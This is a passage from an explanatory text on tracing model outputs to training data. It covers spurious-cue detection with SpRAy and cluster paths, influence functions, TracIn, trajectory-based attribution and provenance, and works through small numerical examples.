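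The tagged pictures came from an online collection of horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had the tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in years of research with the benchmark. The tag is a spurious cue, a feature that occurs alongside the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

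To confirm that the classifier used the tag, the researchers edited some pictures. When they removed the tag from the photograph, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier classified the picture as containing a horse.

This is about as convincing as a test of a finished model gets, though the link to the training data is still an inference from the tag's presence in the training photographs. The inference is hard to doubt here, because the classifier had learned only from PASCAL photographs and the tag appeared on horse pictures in particular. But the experiment doesn't show how large the effect of the tagged photographs was, or how well the classifier would have recognised horses if someone had erased the tags before training.

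The researchers had already seen the tag when looking through heat-maps one at a time, so the horses mainly show that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The aeroplanes are better evidence that it can find a new one. In the neural network's heat-maps for that class, SpRAy picked out a small group with relevance along the top and bottom edges of the picture. An earlier inspection by hand of all 20 classes had missed this pattern. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled out the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border, which produced strips of plain blue for aeroplanes in flight. Changing how they filled the edges strongly affected the network's output.

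Padding added the strips to the photographs in this group. An analyst who looked for what the original photographs have in common would have found aeroplanes against a clear sky, and would have missed some or all of what needed investigating. A retraining test would have to change the padding and keep the photographs.

The heat-maps also showed that only the Fisher vector classifier had learned to rely on hurdles. The neural network's relevance lay on the horse in mid-jump and on the rider's knees, which tend to appear in the same photographs as hurdles. Success rates alone would have suggested that both models relied on hurdles, because both recognised horses more often in photographs that contained them.

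### How well do the groups match known groups in the data?

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections. The original method calculated the eigenvectors (the numbers 1, 1, 0.56 and so on in the example with six heat-maps) but didn't use them to draw the map. The main change in the new version is to feed them to t-SNE, or to a similar program called UMAP, which draws a flat map of the groups for a person to inspect.

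A source tag is an easy cue, since it is either there or not and always sits in about the same place. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested harder cues. They trained small image classifiers on data with a known cue and checked whether SpRAy could sort the images by it. One task was to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Of the 500 smiling faces, 490 had a bold watermark and 10 a faint one, and the unsmiling faces had the reverse. SpRAy should therefore separate the 10 exceptions in each class from the other 490.

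| Images | Cue | True sizes of the two smaller groups | Sizes found | Correct members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, dark or bright | Brightness of background | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Faces, smiling or not | Boldness of watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Ovarian follicles, by maturity | Size of follicle | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |
| Faces, blond or not | Gender | 10 and 10 | No usable groups | – |

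For each group found, the last column gives the share of its members that belonged there. Of the 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, 6 belonged there, so someone who traced that group back to the training data would mostly be looking at the wrong pictures.

Even these results needed a lot of human help. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps, often after trying many settings. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced some of the groups.

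When SpRAy failed to find the expected cue, it sometimes grouped images by another feature. In a set of tissue images from two hospitals, the cue was the colour of the image, which depended on the hospital's equipment, but SpRAy grouped a few images with a black bar across them. The bar happened to occur only in images of healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour. If the classifiers relied on the bar or the background, SpRAy had found spurious cues that nobody had planted, but this could not be measured because there were no labels for these features.

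This was a hard test for SpRAy, because ten very different faces may not produce similar heat-maps and the watermark varied continuously from faint to bold. The method might do better on datasets with hundreds of exceptions, but it was less dependable here than it had seemed with the horse photographs.

### Cluster Paths

Heat-maps show which parts of an image were relevant to a network's output, but not the steps in between. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run the training images through a trained network, record the activations in a few chosen layers, and group each layer's activations with k-means. K-means places a fixed number of centres among the data points so that each point lies close to one of them. A new image gets the number of its nearest centre in each chosen layer. If these numbers are 2, 5 and 1, its cluster path is 2→5→1.

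This reduces thousands of activations to a handful of numbers. The advantage is that many inputs share exactly the same path, so grouping them takes no further work. Each path also comes with a list of the training images that follow it.

To test whether the paths reveal a spurious cue, Kroeger and Bindschaedler planted one. They took small pictures of cats and dogs and put a coloured patch on each, usually red for cats and blue for dogs, with the expected colour on 90% of them. A network trained on these pictures was right 96.5% of the time on test pictures of the same kind, but only 54% of the time when the patches had random colours. It had evidently learned very little about animals. With two clusters in each of three layers and three in the last, 24 paths were possible, but three of them covered 9,997 of the 10,000 images:

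| Cluster path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Colour of patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue in all but 2 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red in all but 5 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The colours match the paths almost perfectly, and the drop to 54% shows that the network relied on colour. The match alone wouldn't show this, because a network can represent something in its activations without using it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also compared the result with several gradient-based heat-maps, which put almost all the attribution on the red and blue patches.

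One of the researchers' four measures of path quality is *weighted-path purity*, the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path. It was 0.96 with the planted cue and 0.54 with random colours. High purity alone doesn't reveal a spurious cue, because a network that recognised cats and dogs flawlessly would also have very pure paths. The researchers exposed the cue by counting the patch colours on each path, which they knew to do because they had put the patches there.

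*Path complexity* is the number of possible paths, $\Omega = \prod_l K_l$, where $K_l$ is the number of clusters in layer $l$. It grows quickly. In a large image model trained on ImageNet, using only four layers, with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, already allows 800,000 paths. The images followed 28,712 of them, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. This left too many groups to inspect by hand, so a language model suggested labels, such as "Cool blue hues", for clusters at which otherwise identical paths diverge.

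*Decision-alignment faithfulness* measures how closely a surrogate model reproduces the network's decisions when given only the cluster path. For a network that sorts celebrity photographs into five hair types, including baldness, it was 81% with five clusters in the last layer and about 90% with 15. The earlier layers alone reached 78%. The increase from 81% to 90% came from dividing the last layer, just before the output, into more clusters, so we learn little from it about the route through the earlier layers.

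*Path agreement* is the share of layers in which an image stays in the same cluster after a disturbance. It was at least 97% with mild random noise. Stronger noise lowered it to 90%, with accuracy at 93%. A 10-degree rotation combined with small shifts and changes of scale lowered it to 77%, with accuracy at 90%. These accuracies seem to count agreement with the network's original outputs, since they start at 100% for a network that is right about 87% of the time. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest that shifting paths could warn of errors before they appear. The results also imply that an image's group can depend on how someone cropped it.

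The hair network shows how people might use the paths. One path for blond hair consisted mostly of women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, and included several brown-haired women whom the network had classified as blond. A path for brown hair contained men in business clothes with short, dark hair. Five of them were labelled "black hair" in the dataset but looked just like the others. Finding such doubtful labels in the training data is useful whether or not they did any harm.

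But the images that follow a path did not necessarily create it, just as a text that activates a learned feature did not necessarily create that feature. The model may have learned to associate warm backgrounds with blond hair because of images on that path, or because brown-haired people in images on other paths mostly stood in front of other backgrounds. The list of images on a path is therefore only a good place to start looking for the cause.

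### Changing the data and watching the explanations

Researchers can also change the training data first and see how the explanations change. In an early example from their 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The best strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The networks learned from a replay memory, which stores past game situations and discards the oldest when it is full. The researchers varied its size from 50,000 to 5 million situations.

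The relevance shifted towards the tunnel during training with every memory size. With the smallest memory, the shift began earlier and was more gradual, and the relevance never became as concentrated on the tunnel. With the largest, the shift came later and was more abrupt. The researchers attribute this to a large memory staying full of clumsy early games for longer. This is plausible, but a larger memory also holds more varied situations, so changing its size doesn't isolate the effect of the early games, as removing only those games would.

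Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten*, examined a much smaller change to the data, the removal of a few people's records. They studied explanations that tell a person what they could change to get a better decision, known as recourse. European data protection law gives people the right to have their data deleted, and a company may then have to update its model, which could make its earlier advice to other customers wrong.

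The problem appears even in a model with one input and one parameter. Suppose a bank predicts a score by multiplying monthly savings, in hundreds of pounds, by a weight. Its training data are the records of four customers, with savings of 1, 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 2, 2, 4 and 12. The least-squares weight is 3.2. An applicant needs a score of 8, so the bank tells her to save £250 a month. Then one of the four customers asks the bank to delete his record.

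| Savings in the deleted record | New weight | Her score if she saves £250 | Savings she now needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 3.2 | 8.0 | £250 |
| £100 | 3.29 | 8.2 | £243 |
| £200 | 3.64 | 9.1 | £220 |
| £300 | 2.0 | 5.0 | £400 |

Three of the four possible deletions do her no harm, and the other one ruins the advice. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure the damage either by the change in her score (3 points in the last row) or by the change in what she has to do (£150). For linear models, an exact formula gives the change in the weights. With a single input it is

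$$w - w_{-i} = \frac{x_i\, r_i}{(1 - h_i)\sum_j x_j^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the error that the model makes on record $i$ and $h_i = x_i^2 / \sum_j x_j^2$ is its leverage, which measures how unusual the input is. For the customer who saves £300, the error is 2.4 and the leverage is 0.6, so the weight falls by 1.2. Unusual records that the model fits badly matter most.

The researchers used records of law students, with first-year grades as the outcome, and of borrowers with home equity lines of credit. People with a predicted score below the median received advice on how to get above it. The researchers then searched for the most damaging deletions by removing the record whose loss would invalidate the most advice, refitting the model, and repeating this for up to 14 records. They checked the result on refitted models.

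Removing five records invalidated up to 95% of the advice with linear models, and removing about nine did the same with a mathematical approximation of a very wide neural network. (These numbers are from the paper's main results. The number of records is given as two in its abstract and one in its list of contributions.) Removing records at random invalidated far less of the advice.

Recourse methods look for the smallest change that is good enough, so everyone who follows their advice ends up close to the threshold. A slight shift in the model can then push most of them back below it at once, which makes the 95% less surprising. The figure therefore doesn't mean that five records determined most of what the model had learned. It is also a worst case, because real customers don't coordinate their requests to cause as much damage as possible. In early tests, leaving out the most influential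 records from the start lowered the share of invalid advice by up to 6 percentage points.

Unlike the edited horse photographs, this experiment shows that particular training records affect explanations, because the researchers deleted the records and refitted the model. The records they found also form a cluster, but their effect may be all they have in common. An analyst who grouped the explanations by similarity would have had no reason to pick out these records.

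### Which change to the data would confirm a cluster?

Retraining the horse classifier without the tagged photographs would remove a fifth of its horse photographs, which alone might make it worse. One remedy is to compare it with a classifier retrained without the same number of untagged horse photographs. Another is to keep every photograph and erase the tags. The right choice depends on the claim being tested. Erasing the tags would show the effect of the tags alone, while leaving out the photographs would show the effect of that source of data, including any benefit from supplying more horses.

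A less demanding option is to continue training the finished model on corrected data, which Delzer and Bender did in several ways. In their simplest dataset, the classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of a small square but had learned to judge the background. It was right 51.1% of the time on a balanced test, which is close to guessing. In one correction method, an image generator altered each training image until the classifier changed its answer. A second model, standing in for a human expert, picked out the images whose correct answer had not changed. The researchers added these images to the training data with their original labels and retrained the classifier's last layer on the enlarged set. Its accuracy rose to 94.5%.

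Another method also retrained only the last layer, on 32 of the original training images, with equal numbers from all four combinations of square and background. This removed the link between background and answer just as thoroughly, but accuracy rose only to 52.1%. The classifier already got all of its training images right, so retraining on these 32 changed it little. The researchers knew that the training data had caused the same spurious cue in both experiments, but if they had tried only the 32 images, they might have concluded that it had not.

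## How is an output traced to single training examples?

In one experiment, Koh and Liang used the records of 20,000 diabetic patients. Testing each record by retraining would have meant training 20,000 more models. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate how the parameters, and so the outputs, would change if one example were given slightly more or less weight in training.

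### Deriving the influence function

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. We give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. Each of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$ in $R(\theta)$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$. We want to find $\Delta$, the resulting shift in the minimising parameters.

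1. At a minimum the gradient is zero. So $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$ before the change, and $\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$ after it.
2. If the shift is small, each gradient changes by roughly its own rate of change times $\Delta$. For $R$, that rate is the Hessian $H$, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of parameters. This gives $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta)\Delta \approx 0$.
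3. The last term multiplies two small quantities, $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$, so we drop it and solve for the shift:

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

For a removal, the right-hand side becomes $\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. The gradient measures how sensitive the loss on $z$ is to changes in the parameters, and the Hessian measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves around $\hat\theta$. Removing one example can move the parameters much further in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in directions where it rises steeply.

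### The mean of four numbers

A very simple model has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts that number for every input. If the training data are 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the loss on each example $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$, the average loss is smallest when $\theta$ is the mean, 5.

The gradient for the value 10 is $\theta - z = -5$. The second derivative is 1 for every value, so $H$ is 1. Removing the 10 should therefore move the estimate by $\frac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-5) = -1.25$. Retraining without it gives the mean of 2, 4 and 4, which is 3.33, so the true shift is −1.67.

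The gap comes from the term we dropped in step 3. The 10 contributes a quarter of the Hessian of 1. Removing it leaves a Hessian of 0.75, so the mean moves further than estimated. Dividing 1.25 by 0.75 gives the exact change, 1.67. The formula for the mean also shows why there is a gap. When the 10 has extra weight $\epsilon$, the mean is $(5 + 10\epsilon)/(1 + \epsilon)$, and the influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$.

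With 1,000 numbers instead of four, the formula would miss only 0.1% of the shift. But a large dataset doesn't help if a few examples determine a parameter almost by themselves. The customer who saved £300 a month had a leverage of 0.6. Deleting his record lowered the bank's weight by 1.2, but the influence function would have predicted a fall of 0.48. It underestimates the effect of a deletion most for unusual records like his.

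### From the parameters to a prediction

To get from the parameters to an output, we multiply the shift by the gradient of the loss on the test case. The predicted change in that loss when $z$ is removed is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Suppose the test value is 6. Its loss under the trained model is 0.5 and its gradient is −1. The formula predicts that removing the 2 will lower this loss by 0.75 and that removing the 10 will raise it by 1.25. The loss actually falls by 0.5 in the first case and rises by 3.06 in the second, so the formula gets the direction of each change right but not its size.

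The Hessian's contribution is clearer in models with many parameters. In the hospital dataset Koh and Liang used, 3 of the 24 children under 10 were readmitted within 30 days. They removed 20 children who weren't readmitted, which left 4 in the training data, 3 of them readmitted. A model trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set. The reason wasn't clear from its parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when they traced one of the wrong predictions, they found that each of the 4 training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, because hardly anything else in the data constrained the weight for being a child.

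Leaving out the Hessian can even reverse the sign of an example's estimated influence. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens. Without the Hessian, every training image of a seven seemed to help the model recognise another seven, though many of them made it worse at this.

### Are influence functions fragile?

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant called damping to it.

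Koh and Liang tried this on a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks and got worse results. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks, often wrong for the deep network ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the network's depth and width, the choice of test image, and weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small.

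Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining normally starts again from the initial parameters, while an influence function describes a small move away from the finished model. (Koh and Liang's own check also continued from the finished model.)
- **Damping.** Adding 0.25 to the Hessian in the mean example would reduce the predicted shift from 1.25 to 1.
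- **Unfinished training.** Suppose training had stopped at 4.8 instead of 5. Removing the 2 and continuing to the end takes the estimate up to 6, but 0.2 of that rise would have happened anyway.
- **Linear approximation.** This is the gap between 1.25 and 1.67.
- **Numerical error.** The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert exactly, so software approximates the result.

Across all their tasks, the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues argue that these are not really errors, because they arise from comparing the estimate with the answer to a different question. They propose a better-matched target, the proximal Bregman response function:

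$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta^s$ stands for the parameters at the moment training stopped, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ departs from the finished model's prediction. The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were, with $\lambda$ as the damping. In other words, the model has to forget $z$ while changing as little else as possible. For the mean example without damping, this gives 3.33, the same as retraining. For neural networks it gives something quite different, as the Spearman correlations with the influence estimates show for networks trained on handwritten digits:

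| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished model | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Noise may explain some of the very poor results in the retraining columns. Each column is based on only 20 deletions of randomly chosen images, and deleting one random digit among thousands probably changes very little. Koh and Liang's test was easier because they used the examples with the largest predicted effects.

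Bae and colleagues show that influence functions estimate a well-defined quantity, and they argue that it is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less useful for working out how the model would have turned out if it had never seen a certain document. Someone who uses it for that is like the auditor who recounted the loans in a leaf without letting the tree change its tests. The dispute continued after their reply. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the reason for the fragility unclear, and they examined how researchers validate the estimates.

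### Following the training run with TracIn

Another approach is to look at what happened during training. When a model takes a small step on example $z$, its parameters move by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This lowers the loss on a test case $z'$ by about $\eta \nabla L(z, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ also improves the prediction on $z'$.

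Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these effects over the saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_k$. They call the method TracIn:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_i).$$

Examples with a positive score are "proponents" of the test case, and those with a negative score are "opponents". The method needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has finished.

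We can train the four-number model this way too. We start the estimate at 0, use all four values in each step, and set the learning rate to 0.8. The estimate moves to 4 and then to 4.8, where we stop. Each value accounts for a quarter of every step, so its products have a weight of 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. For a test value of 6, the final loss is 0.72.

| Training value | First step | Second step | TracIn score | Loss on 6 after training without it |
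|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 4 (each) | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.4 | 14.4 | 3.92 |

TracIn scores all four values as proponents, but leaving out the 2, or one of the 4s, brings the final estimate closer to 6. The 2 has a positive score because it pulled the estimate up from 0 in the first step. Without it, the other values would have pulled the estimate up further. TracIn measures the effect of the steps that happened, while retraining also accounts for what would have happened instead.

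Garima and colleagues make a good argument for preferring the former definition. If a dataset contains copies of an example, deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, so measuring influence by deletion will make every copy seem unimportant, even though together they matter. Which definition is better depends on the purpose of the trace.

The scores in the table add up to 25.6, but the loss fell by only 17.28, from 18 to 0.72. The sum is too high because TracIn uses the gradient from the start of each step for the whole step, and our steps were enormous. With realistic steps, this error hardly matters. On a network for handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978.

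To test the method, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They then ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled image should come near the top, because few other images support its label. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. But a method could be good at finding wrong labels and still misidentify the examples behind a particular output.

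The choice of checkpoints also affected the results. Mislabelled deer and frogs were more prominent at the 30th checkpoint, and trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. On the digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did. By the end of training, the loss has flattened and the gradients are small.

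### How errors build up along the way

TracIn doesn't account for how later steps change the effect of an earlier one. If we leave the 10 out of the first step only, the estimate reaches 2 instead of 4. The second step, with all four values, then takes it to 4.4 instead of 4.8. The difference shrinks from 2 to 0.4 because the second step closes 80% of the remaining distance.

More careful methods include this by multiplying the original disturbance by $(I - \eta_t H_t)$ for every later step $t$, where $I$ stands for no change and $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step. In our example the factor is $1 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.2$. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied where such calculations go wrong by comparing them with a retraining test that dropped one example from one step and repeated the rest of the run exactly.

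The biggest avoidable error was a mismatch between the formula and the training software. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most current models use an optimiser called AdamW, which carries over part of its earlier steps and rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW's real updates. These are some of its Spearman correlations with the retraining test:

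| Model and training data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

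The correction helped in every setting. The 500% improvement in the top row is a rise from almost zero to 0.090, so the ranking at that learning rate is close to useless with either formula.

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps take the model further from the point where the software calculated the gradients, and it accumulates over later steps. Near the end of the run, the corrected method ranked the examples within a step almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on digits. A score is therefore more reliable for something the model learned late than for something it learned early.

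Deng and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On small networks trained on digits, the estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89. They then used the scores to choose training data during a run, looking a fixed number of steps ahead. The best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001, which would make sense if larger steps make predictions inaccurate sooner. The largest model they tested was Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

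### Writing the output as a sum over examples

Some methods rewrite the whole model as a comparison between a new case and the training examples. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are. *TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) builds one for ensembles of decision trees from the paths through the trees. In its simplest form, the kernel counts the trees in which two cases reach the same leaf. In a single loan tree, the applicant would have a similarity of 1 with the 10 loans in the same leaf and 0 with all others. TREX then fits a surrogate that predicts with a weighted sum of these similarities, one for each training example. Brophy and Lowd report that the surrogate approximates the ensembles well. They also report that TREX found important examples better than the alternatives did, which they tested by removing those examples and retraining. But the kernel comes from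 the finished trees, so the explanation leaves out the examples' role in choosing the trees' tests.

For a neural network, a path kernel measures similarity with gradients collected over the whole training run. It is close to TracIn, but it averages the test case's gradient over the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones at each step, rather than taking it at the beginning of the step. This makes the scores add up exactly to the fall in loss. In the four-number example, the gradient for the test value 6 changes from −6 to −2 during the first step, so the average is −4. The scores for 2, 4, 4 and 10 become 0.96, 3.2, 3.2 and 9.92, which add up to 17.28, the amount by which the loss fell. Integrated gradients use the same averaging, but along a line between two inputs.

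Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extended this to networks trained with AdamW. Their decomposition has the form

$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{initial}}(x) - \sum_{s}\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \bar{g}_{s,i}(x)\, u_{s,i}(z_k) - \sum_{s}\sum_{i} \bar{g}_{s,i}(x)\, r_{s,i}.$$

The sums run over training steps $s$, training examples $k$ and parameters $i$. Here $\bar{g}_{s,i}(x)$ is the average gradient of the output with respect to parameter $i$ during step $s$, $u_{s,i}(z_k)$ is the part of that parameter's change that came from example $z_k$, and $r_{s,i}$ is the part that came from weight decay. Adding up the terms for one example gives its score, and adding up the terms for one layer gives that layer's contribution. We can also add up only the terms for one example, in one layer, at one stage of training, to get how much that example contributed through that layer at that stage.

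With 100 points for each average, the sum reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With 10 points, it matched only 74.8% of the classifications made by one of them, a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113.

That transformer is a well-known example of grokking, in which a model first memorises its training data and much later starts to get new cases right. By about step 800, its training accuracy was almost perfect, but its accuracy on new sums was still close to zero. By step 1,939, it got all the new sums right. The scores suggested that the output layer did most of the memorising, that the middle layers then developed a general method, and that the input and output layers finally adapted to it. To check this, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the next layer from the finished model into a new, otherwise random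 network. The new network skipped the memorising phase and learned to generalise within 200 steps, which is good evidence for the role of the middle layers.

After the model had memorised the data, the influence of one training sum on another began to rise and fall regularly with the difference between their answers. So the examples helped to build a circular arrangement of the numbers that all the sums could use, and affected more than just the sums that looked like them.

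They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 37 checkpoints. MLP layers accounted for most of the early learning, and attention layers became more important after about 60,000 steps. But the researchers used a fresh batch of text with the same mixture of languages instead of the original training batches, so this result doesn't identify any document that EuroLLM learned from.

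Although the sum is exact, its terms are not an exact account of what each example caused. In the four-number model, the 2 gets a positive score even though training without it gives a better prediction. With AdamW, removing one example would also change the others' contributions, because the rescaling of each step depends on all the examples' gradients. Eichin and colleagues say that their framework is not designed to provide causal explanations. None of the methods they compared did well at predicting the effect of training on other subsets of the data. Their own scores did about as well as TracIn's and slightly worse than those of a method called TRAK.

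### Which part of the training image mattered?

A score for a training image doesn't show what in the image mattered. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov had already faced the same problem with text in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020). In their convention, a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example, whether or not the prediction is right.

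*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* scores each training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the test image's gradient. It then calculates how this score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly. The result is a heat-map on the training image that depends on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map marks the person when the test image shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

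The method's advantage is clearest when a cue is missing. The researchers put a red square in the corner of every training image of a sheep and left the images of cows alone. The trained network often mistook sheep without a red square for cows. An ordinary heat-map of such a mistake mostly marked the sheep, since the picture had no square to mark. The training images with the highest scores showed sheep with red squares, and the method's maps marked the squares. SpRAy's task with the horses was easier because the source tag was in the pictures it analysed.

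The researchers also measured the effect of the marked pixels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, took images held back from training, and kept only some of the pixels in each, blanking out the rest. After one more training step on such an image, they measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The marked pixels had a clear advantage over random ones when up to 60% were kept. However, keeping the top 30% helped less than keeping the top 10%, so the blanked-out pixels may themselves have odd effects. One extra step on a new image is a weak substitute for training again without the marked regions, although the paper describes it as retraining.

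### From the training example back to the raw data

A training example is rarely the original record. Before training, somebody may have filled in missing values, deleted columns or added artificial examples. Provenance records list these changes. Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, connect them to data attribution to get an "explainable end-to-end" path. If $\mathcal{I}(h(x))$ is the set of influential training examples for the model's output $h(x)$, and $\mathrm{prov}(d)$ is the history of example $d$, the explanation is

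$$\{\mathrm{prov}(d) : d \in \mathcal{I}(h(x))\}.$$

They use TracIn to find the examples and their own program, PROLIT, to record the histories. As a data-preparation script runs, PROLIT stores what each operation did to each value. For large datasets, it can instead store just a sample of the changes, or just the operations and the columns they affected.

Their demonstration uses the passenger list of the *Titanic* and a small network that predicts who survived. For passenger 436, a girl of 14, TracIn ranked passengers 234, 775 and 262 as the most influential. The history of passenger 234 shows that the raw table had no age for her, that the script filled in the median age, and that it then turned her sex into numbers. Her age is therefore a guess, and anyone who thinks that she influenced the prediction because of her age now knows to be careful. (The example gives the filled-in age as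 5, an odd median for a ship on which most passengers were adults, so it is best taken as an illustration of the format.)

TracIn's ranking is less reliable than PROLIT's history, because PROLIT records the changes as they happen, while the ranking is an estimate. Missier and colleagues did not check the ranking by retraining, and they only speculate that the three passengers resemble passenger 436 in age or sex. If TracIn picked the wrong passengers, even a perfect history of them would explain nothing about the prediction.

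In the raw table, passengers 234 and 262 have the same surname and ticket number, but the script deleted both columns before training. TracIn scored these two family members as separate examples, and neither score shows what would happen to the prediction if the whole family were missing from the data.

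## How is the effect of a cluster of training data measured?

The effect of leaving out a whole family from the *Titanic* data differs from the sum of its members' scores. In the loan tree, the separate drops for the branch office's four loans added up to only two-thirds of the drop for the whole cluster, and the gap can be much larger.

A nearest-neighbour model predicts whatever happened in the most similar past case. Suppose the two past loans most similar to a new application are identical and were both repaid, while the next few ended in default. The model predicts repayment. If we remove one copy, the prediction stays the same because the other copy is still the closest case, so each copy's measured effect is 0. If we remove both, the prediction changes to default. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: How Subsets of the Training Data Affect a Prediction* (Brandsæter and Glad, 2020)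 gives duplicates as a reason to measure the effect of groups of data directly.

The sum can also be too large. Suppose the model instead takes a majority vote among the three closest loans, and two different loans were repaid while the third defaulted. Removing either repaid loan flips the prediction, so each scores 1 and the sum is 2, but removing both flips the prediction only once.

| | Two copies, one neighbour decides | Two different loans, majority of three |
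|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the first | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing the second | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### The Shapley value

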